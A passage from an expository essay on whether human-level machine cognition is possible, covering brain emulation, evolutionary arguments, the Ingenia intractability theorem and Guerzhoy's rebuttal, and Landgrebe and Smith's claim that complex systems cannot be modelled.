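Another objection is that no copy of a brain could stay accurate, because brains are probably chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow into large ones. Suppose you start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Two starting values that differ by a billionth will typically lead to unrelated values after about thirty steps, because the difference roughly doubles at each step. Networks of only three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that brains are therefore impossible to simulate if the simulation has to stay close to the original forever.

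An emulation does not have to do that. In the numerical example, the two sequences soon differ in every particular value, but in almost all such sequences, half the values are above 0.5 in the long run. Either one can therefore serve as a typical sequence of this kind. Similarly, an emulated person might choose tea when the original would have chosen coffee, but human-level cognition depends on whether she can still read, plan and hold a conversation.

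The brain's noise supports this reply. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated that one extra spike in a neuron of a rat's cortex causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to, and each of those can have further effects. Chance events must therefore change the detailed activity of a living brain many times a second. Since people keep their abilities despite these changes, those abilities cannot depend on one exact path of activity. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation could be good enough if its errors were smaller than the brain's natural noise, because nobody could then tell its activity apart from activity the original brain could have produced.

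This works only if the errors resemble noise. A model that made every excitatory connection slightly too strong would constantly push the whole network in the same direction, and might produce something like a seizure. A builder would have to find and remove such biases, but they are ordinary modelling mistakes, and chaos does not make them impossible to correct.

Quantum mechanics does limit copying: by the no-cloning theorem, no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A device that copied 0 as 00 and 1 as 11 would turn a superposition of 0 and 1 into a superposition of 00 and 11, because each part of a superposition evolves separately. Two real copies of the input would also include 01 and 10.

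The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in 2013 that a particular person's choices might depend partly on quantum states in her brain. If so, nobody could copy her well enough to predict what she would do, but this would not give her an ability that machines must lack. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation of one individual from a generic one that shows the full range of human behaviour and learning. A generic emulation would be enough for human-level cognition, and its quantum details would only have to be typical of a human brain.

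### Worms, flies and mice

In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) surveyed twenty years of progress in brain emulation and estimated that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. According to their executive summary, reproduced in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, an emulation requires the ability to record the brain's activity, reconstruct its wiring and model it digitally.

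The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, but a map of their connections has not been enough to reproduce its full range of behaviour. John White and colleagues published the nearly complete map in 1986, after tracing the connections through electron microscope images of thin slices. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one affects another. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because some neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they have no direct connection with.

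In 2024 researchers in Beijing linked a detailed model of 136 of the worm's neurons to a simulated body, and the virtual worm zigzagged towards food much as a real one does. The model covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and only a small part of its behaviour.

The fruit fly is a much larger test. In October 2024 an international project called FlyWire published a map of an adult female's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, and his colleagues had used the map to build a working model in which every neuron follows the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs, loses some of the total over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-detecting neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond and which would help to start feeding. Experiments on living flies confirmed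 most of the predictions tested.

That is strong evidence that the wiring determines much of what happens in these circuits. But the model doesn't include learning or hunger, so it would respond to sugar the same way whether the fly was starving or had just eaten. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used another method to fill some of the gaps. They fixed the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits and adjusted the neurons' unknown properties by training the network to detect motion. The activity of the model neurons matched measurements from more than twenty earlier studies.

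Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains at this level of detail. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published results from a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of the mouse's brain. The researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced up the tissue and mapped more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. An artificial neural network trained on such recordings predicted how the neurons would respond to new videos. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms this network is a simulation, not an emulation, because its builders did not assemble it from the mapped neurons and connections.

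In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation had nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and took about half a minute to compute one second of activity. The researchers built the wiring from data on many mice, not from a complete map of one. Their result shows that a supercomputer can run a model of that size, but not that the model would do what a mouse's cortex does.

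Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that computers could handle a detailed model of a fruit fly's brain. Since then, modellers have lacked the necessary measurements. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls data the main bottleneck on its overview page, ahead of hardware and algorithms, and notes that nobody has recorded any organism's full brain at single-neuron resolution. Even where a complete map exists, researchers have not measured the strength of most connections or how each one changes as the animal learns.

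According to the overview, a faithful emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons is increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. Most of the cost of mapping a brain comes from checking the map. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report, cited by Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimated that imaging a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the computer's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. At that rate, checking a map of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $9–26 trillion, so mapping one will require software that makes far fewer mistakes.

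The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now regard human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", and probably a few decades away. This is a forecast, and researchers have yet to emulate even a worm. But the obstacles they have met support Chalmers's second premise. They lack data and money, and the discoveries that have made the work harder, such as chemical signals between unconnected neurons in the worm, have been of processes that a model can include. People also dispute whether anyone could ever write down the equations for a whole human brain.

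### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's second argument relies on evolution rather than on copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles. He argues that if an unthinking process could do that, people should be able to do it too, and much faster, because they can plan. Moravec compared this with flight, since birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

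Chalmers's inference assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, question whether our own existence can show this. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, any beings who wonder about the odds will find that it evolved on theirs, because the other planets have nobody to wonder. This observation selection effect means that we would find that we had evolved whether it was easy or almost impossibly unlikely.

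The objection weakens forecasts of human-level machine cognition much more than it weakens the claim that such cognition is possible. If human intelligence was a freak accident, engineers may not be able to find another route to it for centuries, but its existence still shows that physical processes can produce it. The objection also doesn't affect the emulation argument, since a brain that was unlikely to evolve is no harder to copy. Chalmers came to think that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role, partly because of this objection and partly because evolution may have depended on more complexity than people could reproduce.

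Whether our existence is evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in their own numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms and don't yet know its number.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers of some relevant kind. You would find yourself in a room either way, so you should still consider heads and tails equally likely. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, so you should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads.

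On the first assumption alone, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily. On the second, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence isn't as rare as in the example, because a universe in which it evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the Self-Indication Assumption, but it has the strange consequence that anyone who gives any nonzero probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist, so it would be risky to rest the evolutionary argument on it.

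Evidence from other animals helps even without that assumption. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence, and whatever it required, evolved at least once among our own ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately, as did crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If complex learning and tool use had needed extraordinary luck after the wormlike ancestor, we would not expect to find them in several distant branches.

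This rules out some ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but not all of them. Neurons appeared before octopuses and humans diverged and, according to Shulman and Bostrom, evolved only once, so the lucky step could have come before that split. Crow and octopus brains may also work in ways that do not scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program cannot easily be made more general. And no other animal has reached human level, though Shulman and Bostrom say this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, as humans have done by causing mass extinctions. They conclude that intelligence may still be exceedingly hard to evolve, but that the evidence should raise our confidence in human-level AI.

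### The price of rerunning evolution

One way to use evolution's example is to repeat it in a computer, by letting programs vary and compete. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take from the number of neurons in all animals alive at one time. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which they put at about 10^5, insects have 10^24 neurons in total. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how detailed the model neurons were.

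The upper figure assumes about 10^10 operations a second for each neuron. The lower figure looks too low, because the least demanding models they mention need about one operation a second for each neuron. At that rate, running 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than real time would take 10^34 operations a second, more than 10^15 times what El Capitan can do.

Engineers would not need to repeat all of evolution. Computers run on electricity, so engineers could skip the chemistry that powers cells. Evolution was also not directed at intelligence. Much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and selection often worked against larger brains because they use more energy and take longer to mature. An engineer could test each candidate directly for reasoning ability, in an artificial environment far simpler than the natural world. Shulman and Bostrom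 could not say how much computation this would save, but thought it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from 10^34, a saving of 25 orders of magnitude would put the task within reach of an ordinary laptop, while a saving of 5 would still require more than fifty billion El Capitan supercomputers.

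## Could human-level machines be possible but computationally out of reach?

Emulating every molecule of a brain or rerunning the whole of evolution would take far too much computation, but a critic who calls human-level machines practically impossible also has to rule out every method that needs less. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have ruled out one important method, learning from examples of human behaviour. Engineers train today's language models in roughly this way, on enormous amounts of human-written text.

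The paper doesn't deny that human-level machines are possible in principle. It assumes for the sake of argument that cognition is computation, so that some program does behave as people do, and concludes that finding such a program is intractable. If this is right, the positive argument still holds but the weaker claim is doubtful, because people would have a principled advantage over any machine that had to learn from examples.

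### The learning problem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia. She describes each situation a person might face as a string of n zeros and ones, and each possible behaviour as another string of fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might display in situation s. A distribution D supplies as many examples as she asks for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Van Rooij and colleagues call her task AI-by-Learning:

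Given a size limit K and a way to sample from D, find a program A of size at most K such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but it must be "non-negligible", which means it stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d when n is large. Suppose n is 100, the margin is 1/n, and ten behaviours in every thousand are human-like. Random choice then succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to succeed only 2 per cent of the time. Her method doesn't have to work on every attempt, as long as its probability of success is also non-negligible.

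The other conditions favor her just as much. Her examples contain no errors, she may use any learning method anyone ever invents, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so the authors regard their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

### The reduction

Complexity theorists usually show that a problem is hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve some other problem already known to be hard. The other problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example is a string x of n zeros and ones with a label y, which is 0 or 1. The solver can sample examples, has a size limit k, and knows that one of these is true:

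1. Some efficient program of size at most k always gives the right label.
2. No program of size at most k, however slow, gives the right label with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to decide which of the two cases holds. If n is 100 and c is 1/2, no program in the second case can be more than about 50.1 per cent accurate. The proof relies on a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though the difference between a perfect program and a useless one ought to make this easy.

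NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, as it can check a completed sudoku of any size. P is the class of tractable problems. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The theorem about Ingenia therefore depends on an unproven but very widely accepted assumption of this kind.

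Now suppose that someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method on samples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "case 1". Otherwise, answer "case 2".

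In case 1 a suitable program exists, so the method must sometimes find one that beats chance. Suppose it reaches 51 per cent accuracy in one run out of a hundred. The probability that a thousand runs all fail is only about 1 in 23,000, and a million fresh samples are enough to tell 51 per cent from 50.1. In case 2 no program within the size limit beats chance noticeably, so every run fails the test. All of this takes polynomial time. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, so if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, neither does AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

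The size limit matters because in case 2 a program larger than k might still beat chance, and a method that could return such a program might pass the test in both cases. The paper treats extra memory as simply a larger K. But if the smallest suitable program is far smaller than the new limit, this reduction doesn't show that finding a suitable program is hard.

They infer from the theorem that any system engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind and can at best be a "decoy". They extend this to single capacities such as language and reasoning, which they think are as open-ended as cognition as a whole. They also argue that engineers could not build the parts separately and then join them, because a tractable way of doing both would be a tractable way of building the whole.

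Even on this reading, the theorem covers only machines built from samples of behaviour. A brain scan contains information that D does not, so whole-brain emulation is a different problem.

### What D stands for

The most serious objection comes from Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper, accepted this rebuttal in 2026. The original paper introduces D as the distribution of human behaviour, but its proof uses whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The only requirement on that distribution is that a computer can sample from it in polynomial time, so it may have nothing to do with people.

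A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour but useless on these other distributions. Step 2 of the reduction would then fail, and there would be no contradiction. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every D, but it doesn't rule out a fast method that learns the D people produce.

The appendix to the original paper requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work under that definition, but the proof is then about a learner that can handle anything. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 not to expect such a learner.

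Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with image labelling. The situations become photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures with labels such as "goldfish" and "teapot", and the behaviours become the labels. The proof never uses any fact about people, so the same mathematics would also show that learning to label ImageNet pictures is intractable. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that labelled them well.

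Guerzhoy gives an example that works for pictures of any size, which answers the possible objection that the network succeeded only because its pictures were small and that the difficulty would explode with larger ones. The task is to learn to separate pictures whose average brightness is below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. A learner can average the pixels in each example and put the cut-off between the two groups. The work grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, so the task is tractable at any size, but the same proof would imply that it is intractable.

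The brightness learner shows where the proof goes wrong. If someone fed it the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, it would look for a cut-off and usually find nothing useful, even if a perfect program existed. Its failure wouldn't show which case was true or how well it sorts pictures. A learner of human behaviour could fail in the same way and still be very good at learning human behaviour.

The paper also claims that existing AI systems miss even the low standard in the theorem, which people can check directly. For short typed questions, this is hard to believe. There are about 10^143 strings of 100 letters and spaces. Even if 10^24 of them were sensible replies to a question, the probability that a random string would be one of them is 10^−119. A chatbot that replied sensibly only once in a hundred attempts would beat chance by almost a full percentage point, and the chatbots of 2024 did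 far better than that. This counts against the paper's description of existing systems, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations get longer.

They do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. Two of them, van Rooij and Guest, repeated the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They again treat the intractability of training machines to human-level cognition as an established result and call the products decoys, which they think careful tests can easily unmask. Much of the article is advice to psychologists. In a news item from Radboud University, van Rooij warns researchers not to rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code". That advice might be sound even if the theorem doesn't apply to human behaviour, since a machine can perform well without explaining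 how people think.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

A problem is hard in the worst case if every method is slow on some examples of it, even if most examples are easy. For instance, it is NP-hard in general to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. But if the network has 100 points and a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked, the answer is almost always "no" and can be found quickly. Four points that are all linked to one another need four colours, so a network containing such a group can't be coloured with three. Any four points have six pairs, so the probability that they are all linked is 1/64. The network contains nearly four million groups of four, of which about 61,000 are fully linked, and a search will typically find one after about 64 attempts.

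A special structure can also make a problem easy. Guerzhoy uses the example of satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every condition on a list. SAT is NP-hard in general, but tractable if no condition involves more than two variables. Suppose the conditions are "x or y", "not-x or y" and "not-y or z". If y is false, the first condition makes x true and the second makes x false, so y must be true. The third condition then makes z true. Following forced choices like these takes polynomial time, while trying every combination of 100 variables could take 2^100 attempts. Showing that human behaviour is hard to learn therefore requires examining human behaviour itself, just as showing that a particular SAT problem is hard requires examining that problem.

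Learning theorists know the limits of worst-case results well. *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* describes the distribution in the standard theory as an adversary, and says the theory is arguably too demanding because it lets that adversary produce examples that no efficient process could generate. The Ingenia Theorem is less extreme, since it requires that a computer can sample the distribution D efficiently. But this still allows distributions that no human would ever produce, such as strings scrambled by a cryptographic function.

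Hirahara, whose theorem the proof relies on, has also studied problems drawn at random. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, by Hirahara and Nanashima, ties the average difficulty of NP to the average difficulty of estimating the length of the shortest program that fits the data about as well as possible. In other work, they show that an efficient form of learning from sequences is feasible if NP problems are easy on average. Nobody knows whether NP problems are easy on average, and proving P ≠ NP would not settle it, since a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on average. Hirahara and Nanashima also describe, without unproven assumptions, which sources of sequences allow efficient learning, in terms of a kind of data compression. A proof about Ingenia's task would need a result of that sort about the sequences people produce.

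### Learning with the right assumptions

No learner can generalise without assuming something. Suppose the situations are the eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, and each has a label of 0 or 1. There are 2^8 = 256 ways to label them. A learner who assumes nothing and has seen the labels of five strings still has eight possible labellings left. Each unseen string is labelled 0 in four of them and 1 in the other four, so the learner can only guess its label.

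A second learner assumes that the label always copies one particular digit or is always its opposite, which leaves only six possibilities. She sees 011 with the label 1, so the label copies the second or third digit or is the opposite of the first. Then she sees 010 with the label 1, which rules out the third digit. Finally she sees 110 with the label 1, which rules out the opposite of the first. The label must copy the second digit, so she can label all five remaining strings correctly. With 100 digits instead of three, her assumption leaves 200 possibilities, and eight well-chosen examples can be enough to identify the right one. If her assumption is false, she may be no better off than the first learner.

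Computer scientists call such an assumption an inductive bias. The network that learned ImageNet in 2012 was convolutional, meaning it looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This suits photographs because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy argues that a proof that human behaviour is computationally out of reach would have to show that no inductive bias makes it learnable. He accepts that engineers may never find a good enough bias, but nobody has proved that they can't.

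According to a report in the Dutch-studies journal Neerlandistiek (2024) on a talk by van Rooij, the theorem is that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification is important because an inductive bias is such an assumption.

One could try to rescue the proof by looking for human behaviour that is unlearnable. People with pen and paper can follow almost any algorithm, including one that encrypts messages, so perhaps human behaviour does contain the hard distributions the proof needs. Guerzhoy doubts that this works. If the data include the person's written steps, learning may be much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key, learning can become impossible simply because the learner lacks that information. Suppose a clerk encrypts each message by adding a fresh random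 string that only she can see. Neither a machine nor a colleague can predict what she writes down, so this behaviour gives people no advantage over machines.

Children are a better guide to whether suitable assumptions exist. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in *The New York Times* in 2023 that a child acquires language quickly and from "minuscule data". They were criticising language models, but their point also shows that at least one physical system starts with suitable assumptions. Children do get more than samples of behaviour, since they can ask questions, try things out and be corrected. An engineer could give a machine the same opportunities, but would still have to find a starting point as good as a child's, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce.

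### Did evolution solve an intractable problem?

In his taxonomy of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy uses evolution to challenge the view that no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced such beings on Earth. So, he argues, either P = NP and the problem was tractable after all, or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and perhaps a selection effect explains why we are on the planet where it happened. Guerzhoy thinks doubting that P ≠ NP is clearly the better option, since a fair number of people who have thought about the question already doubt it.

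The dilemma doesn't refute the Ingenia Theorem itself, because natural selection did not solve AI-by-Learning. Ingenia has to match a distribution of behaviour that already exists. Evolution had an easier task because it had no examples of human behaviour to match, and whatever the people it produced did became human behaviour. So imitating people could be intractable even though producing them was not.

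But if the critics give this reply, they have to give up their broader conclusion. A machine can be as capable as an average person without behaving as people do, so an engineer doesn't have to meet Ingenia's target either. DeepMind's AlphaZero became a superb chess player in 2017 by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Its method is harder to extend to most human tasks because they have no clear winner. Still, a proof that imitation is intractable would not cover machines that learn from success and failure. The claim in the 2024 paper's abstract, that creating systems with human-level cognition is intractable, is broad enough for Guerzhoy's dilemma to apply.

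The dilemma also leaves out the possibility that evolution solved an easy case of a generally hard problem, as with the three-colour puzzle. "Intractable" describes how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger, while evolution had to solve only one case of a particular size. Natural selection succeeded because it could keep small improvements and build on them, which works only if useful improvements are small steps apart. It did not have time to try everything. If the 10^25 neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate each performed one operation a second for a billion years, they would perform about 3 × 10^41 operations. That is enough to try every combination of only about 138 yes-or-no choices, while the human genome has some three billion letters.

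This third possibility is consistent with P ≠ NP and needs no extraordinary luck, so Guerzhoy's evidence against P ≠ NP is weaker than he thinks. P = NP would explain our existence only if natural selection used a fast method, and nobody has suggested how it could. The third possibility also makes human-level machines more plausible, because engineers can keep small improvements and build on them too. The search for human-level intelligence would be as hard as the critics say only if evolution had been extraordinarily lucky, and even then engineers could try to copy the human brain.

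### The frame problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty lay in thinking itself. His best-known argument for this, in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), concerns the frame problem, which is how a thinker who learns something new can tell which of her other beliefs it affects. If she hears that a friend has moved to Lisbon, she should revise her beliefs about the friend's address and who will feed the friend's cat, but not about the boiling point of water. Almost any belief could turn out to matter. A computer can check a hundred beliefs one at a time, but some matter only in combination, and a hundred beliefs have about 10^30 combinations.

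Guerzhoy classifies this as a conjecture about intractability. The frame problem is intractable in general, but Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve it exactly, and the fact that they often forget the cat shows that they don't. A human-level machine could forget things about as often as people do. When a person hears the news, her brain responds within seconds using a limited number of neurons, so she isn't searching through 10^30 combinations and must be using some shortcut that works well enough. If the shortcut is an ordinary computation, a machine can use it too, once somebody has found it or the machine has learned it.

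Van Rooij has argued since 2008 that all human cognition must be tractable, and the Ingenia Theorem allows for this. Ingenia's difficulty is finding the program, not running it. So Fodor and van Rooij and colleagues make different objections, and Guerzhoy's classification separates them:

| Claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|
| No computer can produce it | Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
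| Computing it may take too many steps | Fodor's frame problem |
| Language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia Theorem |
| Language models cannot represent it | The comparison with "stochastic parrots" |
| It is not a computational process at all | The claim that text without any link to the world cannot teach meaning |

The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Guerzhoy interprets it as comparing language models to n-gram models, which choose each word based only on the previous few. An n-gram model cannot add arbitrarily long numbers, because the first digit of the answer can depend on digits further back than the model uses. This proof applies to language models only if they have the same limit.

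Guerzhoy traces many objections back to the question of what a network can learn, including two that at first seem to be about what it can contain. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that human-level language requires an internal model of the world, which language models lack. Judea Pearl, who studies causal reasoning, argues that language models cannot reason about the effects of interventions. But mathematicians have proved that large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, so a network that contains a model of the world probably exists. The dispute is then over whether training on text would ever produce such a network.

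Such disputes depend on evidence, and confident predictions in them have failed. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller noticed that the language model GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and predicted that no model trained purely on text would be able to. Within months GPT-3, a larger model of the same type, could do it. Guerzhoy suggests that either the training had not yet reached its limits or text alone can teach something like a model of the world. Bender and Koller's view also leaves room for machines that learn from more than text, for example from pictures or from computer code paired with the results it should produce.

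## Are people and their surroundings too complex to model?

Van Rooij and colleagues assumed that some program behaves as people do, and asked how long it would take to find. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith see a more basic obstacle. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that no mathematical model can capture a person well enough to run on a computer. They kept this argument in the second edition (2025) and defended it in an October 2026 essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

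### An argument from two materialists

The argument runs:

1. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. People are complex systems, and so are the natural and social surroundings they deal with.
3. Nobody can ever obtain an adequate model of such a system, meaning one whose errors don't matter for the purpose at hand.

Therefore no machine will ever have general intelligence.

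Landgrebe and Smith are materialists. They accept that a computer could work out what a brain will do if someone supplied the right equations and the brain's initial state, but they deny that anyone could supply them. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they don't claim that the brain does anything uncomputable.

By "complex" they don't mean complicated. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but they call it a "logic system" because explicit equations determine what it does. Landgrebe and Smith (2024), in a reply to critics of the book, list seven properties of complex systems. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, explains them roughly like this:

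| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part appear |
| Element-dependent | Different kinds of part interact in different ways |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act at once |
| Non-ergodic | Averages over possible states do not predict the system's path |
| Driven | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down |
| Context-dependent | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
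| Chaotic | Small differences grow into large ones |

Landgrebe and Smith say that any one of these properties makes a system complex, and that human intelligence has all seven. But a system with one of them can still be easy enough to model. Three bodies that attract one another by gravity can move chaotically, and no general formula gives their paths. Simon (2024) points out in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that NASA's approximations were still good enough to hit an asteroid 160 metres wide, 7 million miles away, and change its orbit. He also grants that NASA cannot predict the weather a month ahead. Whether a model is adequate therefore depends on what it is for.

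### Ergodicity and changing conditions

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average of X along a single history, and the right side is the average over all possible histories. Someone who tosses a fair coin ten thousand times gets heads about half the time, and if ten thousand people each toss a fair coin once, about half of them get heads.

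Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with £100 and flips a fair coin each round. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But in the long run a single player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. She therefore typically loses about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds the average wealth should be about £13,150, while the typical player has about 52 pence, because a few extremely lucky players raise the average.

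A learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on training examples. This average reliably predicts its later errors only if later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that the same situations turn up with the same probabilities. Computer scientists call a change in these probabilities distribution shift. A program that had learned from records up to 2019 to predict how crowded trains would be would have been badly wrong in April 2020. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so later conditions will always differ from the training data and no sample of human behaviour can be adequate.

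Distribution shift is a real weakness of trained systems, but a process can be non-ergodic without it. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two trick coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Half of all the coins land heads, but any single coin always lands the same way, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet the distribution never changes, and anyone who has seen a coin land once can predict all its later tosses.

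Peters's gamble is also easy to simulate, although it is non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, because these lack recurrent patterns. But their argument then depends on the claim that human life has too few regularities to learn from, rather than on ergodicity, and they acknowledge that language models have learned mostly correct syntax.

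They also give the example of a bottle of water, whose molecules move ergodically when it is at rest in equilibrium but not when someone heats it. By ignoring the molecules, anyone can still calculate that a two-kilowatt kettle needs a little under three minutes to bring a litre of water from 20°C to the boil.

A program may still do well when conditions change. Learning theory no longer guarantees that it will, but nobody has such a guarantee about people either. Passengers in April 2020 had no experience of a pandemic, but they had heard the news and stayed at home. A program that kept learning, or that could use the news, might have adjusted too.

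### Three replies to Deutsch

Deutsch's principle implies that a universal computer could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They are right, though the physics that matters in a brain is much better tested than the principle as a whole.

They also reply that a simulation needs equations and a starting state that nobody can obtain. A brain contains roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Nobody will ever measure all that. But a builder would need to measure it all only if an emulation had to include every detail, and the number of particles doesn't show that it must.

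Their last reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would only reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system. But a living brain doesn't predict its environment exactly either. If the simulation received the same sights and sounds as a person and responded as she would, it would deal with surprises as well as she does. Judged by behaviour, it would have human-level cognition, so this reply gives no reason to doubt that a simulated brain would be enough.

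### Unknown mathematics or impossible mathematics

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist William Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith support only the claim that no known mathematical method can model complex systems, although they assert that no such method could exist.

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine, which would break a known physical law. They illustrate mathematical impossibility with the problem of deciding whether any given program will stop, which is provably unsolvable. But they identify no law that an intelligent machine would break, and they offer no proof that such a machine is impossible. Rapaport notes that their wording is often more cautious than their conclusion, as when they write of "any known type of mathematical model".

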